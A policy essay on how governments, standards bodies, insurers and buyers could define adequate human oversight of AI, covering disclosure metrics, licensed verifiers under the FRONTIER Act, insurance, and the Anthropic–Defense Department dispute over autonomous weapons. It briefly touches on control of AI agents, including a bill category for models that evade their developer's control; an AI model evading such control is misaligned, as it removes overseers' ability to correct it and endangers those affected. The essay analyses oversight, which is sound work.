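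The Commission replies that public authorities keep control at the start and end of the process. It writes the request for a standard and decides whether to cite the result, and member states and the European Parliament can formally object after citation. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications", though it planned to consider this only if the finished standards proved inadequate.

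These safeguards protect against a standard that contradicts the law, but they are weaker where the law is vague, because the Commission accepts that it may not interfere in the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. If the committee chose a lax limit on residual risk, the Commission would have to show that the limit failed to meet a law that sets no numerical limit.

McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that companies must have a competent person overseeing high-risk AI by December 2027 but that nobody explains how. Without a standard, each vendor would still have to make its own value judgment about how many wrongful rejections to accept, and applicants would be even less likely to find out what it had decided.

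## Ways to make a shared standard

The European standard will apply in one market, and mainly to the companies that build AI. Governments, insurers and buyers have other ways to settle what human oversight requires, and some of these also apply to the companies that use AI.

| Option | Who writes the definition | Who enforces it | Stage by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International vocabulary and guidance | Standards bodies, government agencies and expert groups | Nobody, unless a law or contract refers to it | Drafts and consultations |
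| Mandatory disclosure | Legislators or regulators | Regulators, helped by anyone who reads the figures | Partial rules in a few industries |
| Licensed private regulators | The private regulators, within goals set by government | Government, through licences and fines | Bills |
| Insurance and liability | Insurers and courts | Insurers, through prices and refusals; courts, through damages | AI exclusions and a few specialised policies |
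| Purchasing contracts | Buyer and seller | Buyer and seller, if necessary in court | In use |

### International vocabulary and guidance

ISO/IEC 42105, a draft international standard from the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, is devoted entirely to human oversight. It gives guidance on human oversight, which the scope statement from ISO/IEC (2025) defines as "human control and monitoring of AI systems". This definition combines control and monitoring, which Manheim and Homewood want to keep separate. On 24 November 2025, the draft went to national standards bodies for a vote. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025) gave German readers until 16 February 2026 to comment, at a price of at least €74.40. The British draft, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42105* (2025), is identical to the international text, so the same definition could apply in many countries.

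The document is a guidance standard, as its title indicates, so it contains recommendations rather than requirements, and an auditor cannot certify a company against it. A lender could adopt the definitions, ignore the advice and still mention the standard in its annual report. The standard is more likely to have an effect through other documents that borrow its terms. Langer and colleagues list it among the texts meant to guide tests of whether companies comply with oversight rules.

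The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes two early documents, a request for information on agent security and a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. NIST also planned sessions with people from finance, health care and education, according to the law firm Pillsbury. This work could help an employer find out, for example, which agent deleted a shared branch of code and who had given it permission. But an agent can have a verified identity and valid permission while nobody is paying attention to what it does.

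The World Economic Forum's Agent Capability and Authorization Profile is more like a job description. It defines what an agent may do, in what context and under whose oversight, according to *The missing layer of AI governance is the human one* (Wang, 2026). A lender's profile might state that an agent may ask applicants for missing payslips but may not make loan offers, and that the credit manager oversees it. Wang, who helped develop the profile, says that neither it nor the larger frameworks were designed to help a person decide whether to trust a system with a particular decision. Wang's own method, the subject of a forthcoming book, is meant to fill that gap. The criticism holds regardless of that method, because naming the credit manager in a profile does not establish how often the manager checks the agent's work.

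The main danger with all three projects is that companies will agree on terms without changing their practices. Driverless car companies have used the shared vocabulary of SAE J3016 for years, but none of the seven that Senator Markey asked would say how often people intervene.

### Publishing a few measures

A law could instead require companies to publish how their oversight works in practice. No country yet requires companies that use AI for important decisions to report general figures on review coverage, time per review and override rates. The nearest precedent is the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes online platforms report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated content moderation. The largest platforms must also report how many people they assign to moderation.

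Suppose the lender with 10,000 decisions a day had to publish figures every quarter. Over 60 working days it decides 600,000 applications, and its staff review the 5% that the software flags. The disclosure could look like this:

| Measure | Lender's figure | How to improve the figure without improving the oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Review coverage | 30,000 of 600,000 decisions (5%), all selected by the software | Count a file as reviewed if somebody opens it for a second |
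| Time per review | Median of 1 minute 50 seconds | Leave files open during lunch |
| Override rate | 2,400 of 30,000 reviewed decisions (8%) | Make trivial changes, such as reducing a loan by €1 |
| Planted errors caught | 130 of 200 (65%) | Plant obvious errors |
| Correct decisions wrongly changed, in the same test | 6 of 200 (3%) | Use easy cases, or tell reviewers when the test is running |

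The choice of statistic affects how thorough reviews appear. If reviewers spend five seconds on nine files out of ten and 20 minutes on the tenth, a company free to choose would publish the average of just over two minutes rather than the median of five seconds.

The override rate is the hardest figure to interpret alone because it includes both corrected errors and correct decisions that reviewers wrongly changed. If the lender's reviewers catch 65% of errors and wrongly change 3% of correct decisions, as the last two rows show, then 2,400 overrides imply that about 2,420 of the 30,000 flagged decisions were wrong. The reviewers corrected about 1,570 of these and wrongly changed about 830 correct decisions, so about a third of the overrides introduced errors. About 1,680 errors remain after review, roughly 30% fewer than before.

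That estimate depends heavily on the size of the test. Reviewers who wrongly change 5% of correct decisions could easily make only six wrong changes in 200 cases. At that rate, the 2,400 overrides would correct about 975 errors and introduce about 1,425, so the lender would do better without the review. Adding 2,000 correct decisions to the test would narrow the uncertainty to about one percentage point either way. Reviewing them at two minutes each would add 67 hours per quarter to the 1,000 hours the reviewers already spend.

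Companies will object that such figures reveal trade secrets or invite unfair comparisons. The second objection is reasonable as long as companies count differently, as May Mobility pointed out about interventions in driverless cars. A regulator would therefore have to define what counts as a review or an override before requiring anyone to report them. It would also have to check some of the figures, because otherwise no one could tell invented figures from measured ones.

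Publishing numbers also creates a risk that companies will improve their numbers without improving oversight. A lender under pressure to show a high override rate could tell reviewers to change more decisions, even though most of them were right. This risk is a good reason to publish the measures together and not to set a target for any one of them.

### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies. They think governments lack the knowledge and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves do not answer to the public. The government would set the results it wants, and the regulators would compete to find the best way of achieving them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed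 regulator. The government would withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients fell short of those results.

For lending, the government might decide that a lender may wrongly refuse no more than 1% of creditworthy applicants. One private regulator could require its clients to have people read a random sample of decisions, while another could rely on planted errors and automatic limits. To compare them, the government would have independent experts re-examine applications. If the experts checked 400 files from creditworthy applicants per regulator, a measured rate of about 1% would have a margin of error of about one percentage point, so the government could barely distinguish a 1% rate from a 2% rate. Checking about 1,500 files per regulator would halve the margin of error and still be affordable.

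The scheme works less well for disasters. If a private regulator's clients have never caused a catastrophe, they may be safe or they may have been lucky, and the government cannot wait for enough catastrophes to find out which. It therefore has to judge the private regulator's methods, which requires expertise the scheme assumes it lacks. Who pays the private regulator is also a problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they sold, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later failed.

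California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have made the arrangement voluntary. The original bill would have let the state attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The legislature did not pass it that year. Protection from lawsuits gives developers a reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the certifying body with the weakest requirements.

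Congress has a compulsory version before it, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, dated July 2026, has not become law. It calls the private regulators independent verification organisations, and they would work as follows:

1. An applicant for a licence gives the Commerce Department a plan of the benchmarks and methods it will use. The department must find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.
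2. Within a year of the first suitable licence, every very large developer must hire a licensed verifier. "Very large" means revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years.
3. The verifier gets access to the developer's records, staff and systems. At least every six months, it reports to the department and the developer at the same time on whether the safeguards are adequate.
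4. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether that is enough.
5. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

A developer that breaks these rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. If a verifier finds an imminent risk of catastrophe, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model.

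The bill goes well beyond the White House accord, whose auditors check each company against its own standards and don't have to publish anything. The bill's verifiers judge whether the safeguards are good enough, but the test is vague. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Two honest verifiers could weigh a possible cancer drug against a small chance of a major cyberattack and reach opposite conclusions, and the developer chooses which one to hire.

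The bill has some protection against lenient verifiers. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turned out to fall short, and Congress's audit office would report every year on the verifiers' independence. But the bill would also give licensed verifiers immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victims would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence". Few firms might take on the work without some immunity, but under this provision a careless verifier would risk losing only its licence.

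One category in the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that, "with no meaningful human oversight or intervention", carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The bill's list of definitions does not include "meaningful human oversight", so a developer could argue that conduct falls outside the category because an employee clicked "approve", however quickly. Another category, for models that evade their developer's or user's control, would still cover some of these cases.

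Even if it passed, the bill would not affect the lender, because it regulates only developers of the most powerful models.

### Insurance and liability

An insurer that pays for a company's mistakes has a reason to care about its oversight. Suppose the lender's mistakes lead to €1 million a year in claims, and more careful review would cut those claims by 30%. The insurer could lower the premium by up to €300,000, which would pay for 10,000 hours of review at €30 an hour. Reviewing the flagged 5% of applications takes only about 4,250 hours a year. The insurer would want evidence before granting the discount, and could ask for the lender's test results without waiting for a law to require them.

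So far, much of the insurance industry has moved towards excluding AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies since January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for some professional and management policies, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. Under an exclusion that broad, the lender gets no cover whether its reviewers spend two minutes or 14 seconds on a file, so the policy gives it no reason to choose the longer review.

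A few specialist companies combine assessments of AI systems with insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, has written its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and combines audits against it with insurance. Armilla, which works with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, assesses AI systems and sells cover for losses when they perform badly. Unlike most standards bodies, these companies can lose money if their standards are too lax. But they have few past claims to show them which kinds of oversight prevent losses. A law requiring companies to report incidents would help them learn this.

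Insurers have reason to demand better oversight only where their customers could be held liable for harm. From 9 December 2026, the EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to newly marketed products and treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective AI system can claim against its maker without proving negligence. But the directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses or discrimination. An applicant wrongly refused a loan would have to claim under another law, and one who never learns of the mistake will not claim at all. Insurers would therefore probably press for better review of insulin doses sooner than for better review of loan refusals.

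### Purchasing contracts

A buyer can already demand good oversight in a contract if it can check what it gets. The bank in the earlier example, which could not tell a vendor's two-minute reviews from another's 14-second ones, could plant errors among the applications. It could then pay €1.25 per application if the vendor caught enough of them and €0.20 if not. The careful vendor, whose costs are €1.00 per application, would earn €0.25 on each, while a vendor that hurried and failed would earn €0.08. This contract solves the bank's problem without a regulator, but it protects applicants only as far as the bank wants to.

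Contracts can also reduce oversight, or leave it undefined, if the stronger party prefers that. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, had a dispute over such terms.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude models for national security work. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Under the terms set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic allowed offensive cyber operations and other uses that it forbids to ordinary customers, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

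These limits were only contract terms. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model, so it could do little except ask. According to press reports cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Anthropic did ask the department about its use of Claude, and officials worried that the company would try to restrict that use.

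In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with a senior official, Emil Michael, from December to March. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused. On the day of the deadline President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing business with the company.

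Hegseth made the department's main argument when he told Anthropic that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Soldiers need to know that a tool will work when they need it, and an elected government, answerable to voters and courts, has a stronger claim than a company to decide how the military fights. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that operations become uncertain when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The department also denied wanting the uses Anthropic feared. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

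Anthropic's argument is about what the technology can do. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and wrote that autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence. But he wrote that today's models are not reliable enough to power them. On surveillance, Anthropic thought existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. It repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic's case is stronger because it knows its model's failures better than any customer does, but it was also defending a reputation for safety that its business partly depends on.

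### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The department has its own standard for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which requires them to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The Congressional Research Service explains that this does not require a human in the loop. A person must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but it may then select and attack targets by itself.

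Suppose a commander studies an area, concludes that only enemy vehicles are there and sends a drone to destroy any vehicles it finds in the next hour. The drone chooses each target itself. The commander's decision could satisfy the directive, but Anthropic's restriction would have kept Claude out of that drone because nobody approves the individual attacks. Parnell's promise of "human involvement" is therefore compatible with a weapon that Anthropic would call fully autonomous. The dispute was partly about power and partly about where in the process a human has to be involved. It was also largely hypothetical, since the department is not publicly known to use Claude or any similar model in autonomous weapons.

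No outside definition could settle the matter. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the directive's phrase has lacked a clear meaning, and Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) finds no agreement even on the term "autonomous weapons".

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to supply some of the missing content in its draft of the annual defence bill. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, receive adequate data about it, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record how it selected targets, and the department would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. These provisions are much better than the directive's phrase at addressing what operators know and can do. But as the Arms Control Association describes them, they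 do not set how many weapons one operator may supervise or how much time the operator must have to intervene. An operator watching 40 drones, each giving ten seconds' warning before an attack, might have all the required controls and no realistic chance to use them.

### Where the dispute stands

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company, finding that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticising official views on AI. She noted that the department had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind. The department could choose another supplier but could not retaliate. The ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban.

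On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one, so Anthropic remained shut out of military contracts. The majority found it reasonable to fear that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause operations to fail, as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will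 probably rehear it, because it has reversed similar panel rulings in the government's favor in three major cases since 2018.

The courts' decision about the punishment will not define adequate human oversight of a weapon, and negotiation did not define it either. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. A seller that insists on oversight can lose the customer to one that does not. The people the weapons or surveillance might harm had no part in the talks.

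The case does show how fast a large buyer can spread a rule. In January Hegseth ordered the department to include the "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. A government that wanted more oversight could require planted-error tests or published override rates from all its suppliers in the same way, and no supplier would lose business by agreeing.

### Common words and separate thresholds

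Most of these options work better together. If ISO/IEC 42105 or a similar text defined what counts as a review and an override, regulators could require companies to publish the figures, and outside auditors could plant the errors and check the counts. Insurers and buyers could then reward good results without designing their own tests. Small companies could publish the figures but skip the yearly audit, which would cost them far more per decision than it would cost a large lender.

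Broad legal immunity fits badly with the other ways to make a shared standard. If certification protects a developer from lawsuits, its insurer can expect fewer claims and has less reason to ask about oversight. The certifier then becomes the only check, and under the FRONTIER Act the certifier would be largely immune as well.

The right amount of human review varies too much for one general standard with fixed thresholds. Requiring people to review every decision could save lives with an insulin pump, but could add more errors than it removes at a lender with accurate software. Such a standard would still cover employers and retailers that have no specialised regulator, and would let customers compare any two companies.

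The case is therefore stronger for a common vocabulary with thresholds set for each sector, provided that disclosure is compulsory everywhere. The vocabulary could be short. For example, a decision would count as "reviewed" only if a person opened the case, saw information beyond the AI's recommendation and had the power to change the result. Companies would have to state separately whether the review happened before or after the decision took effect. If ProPublica's account is right, Cigna's doctors did not meet this definition of review for the claims they signed in batches. The recruiter who read 20 of 500 applications reviewed 4% of them. A financial regulator could then set a minimum catch rate for refused loans, and a health regulator could set a higher one for refused treatment.

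Sector regulators may set weak thresholds under pressure from the companies they supervise. They may also set different thresholds for no good reason, as American states have done with health insurers, though shared definitions would at least make the differences visible. Companies in industries without a regulator would face no threshold. They would only have to publish their figures, which a buyer, an insurer or a journalist might read.

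AI agents are the main exception, because a bank and a hospital may use the same coding agent, and its maker cannot build a different stop button for each. A general standard makes sense for what the product must offer, such as a reliable way to interrupt it, a log of its actions and permission settings whose names mean the same thing in every product. The bank and the hospital would still need their own rules on which actions a person must approve.
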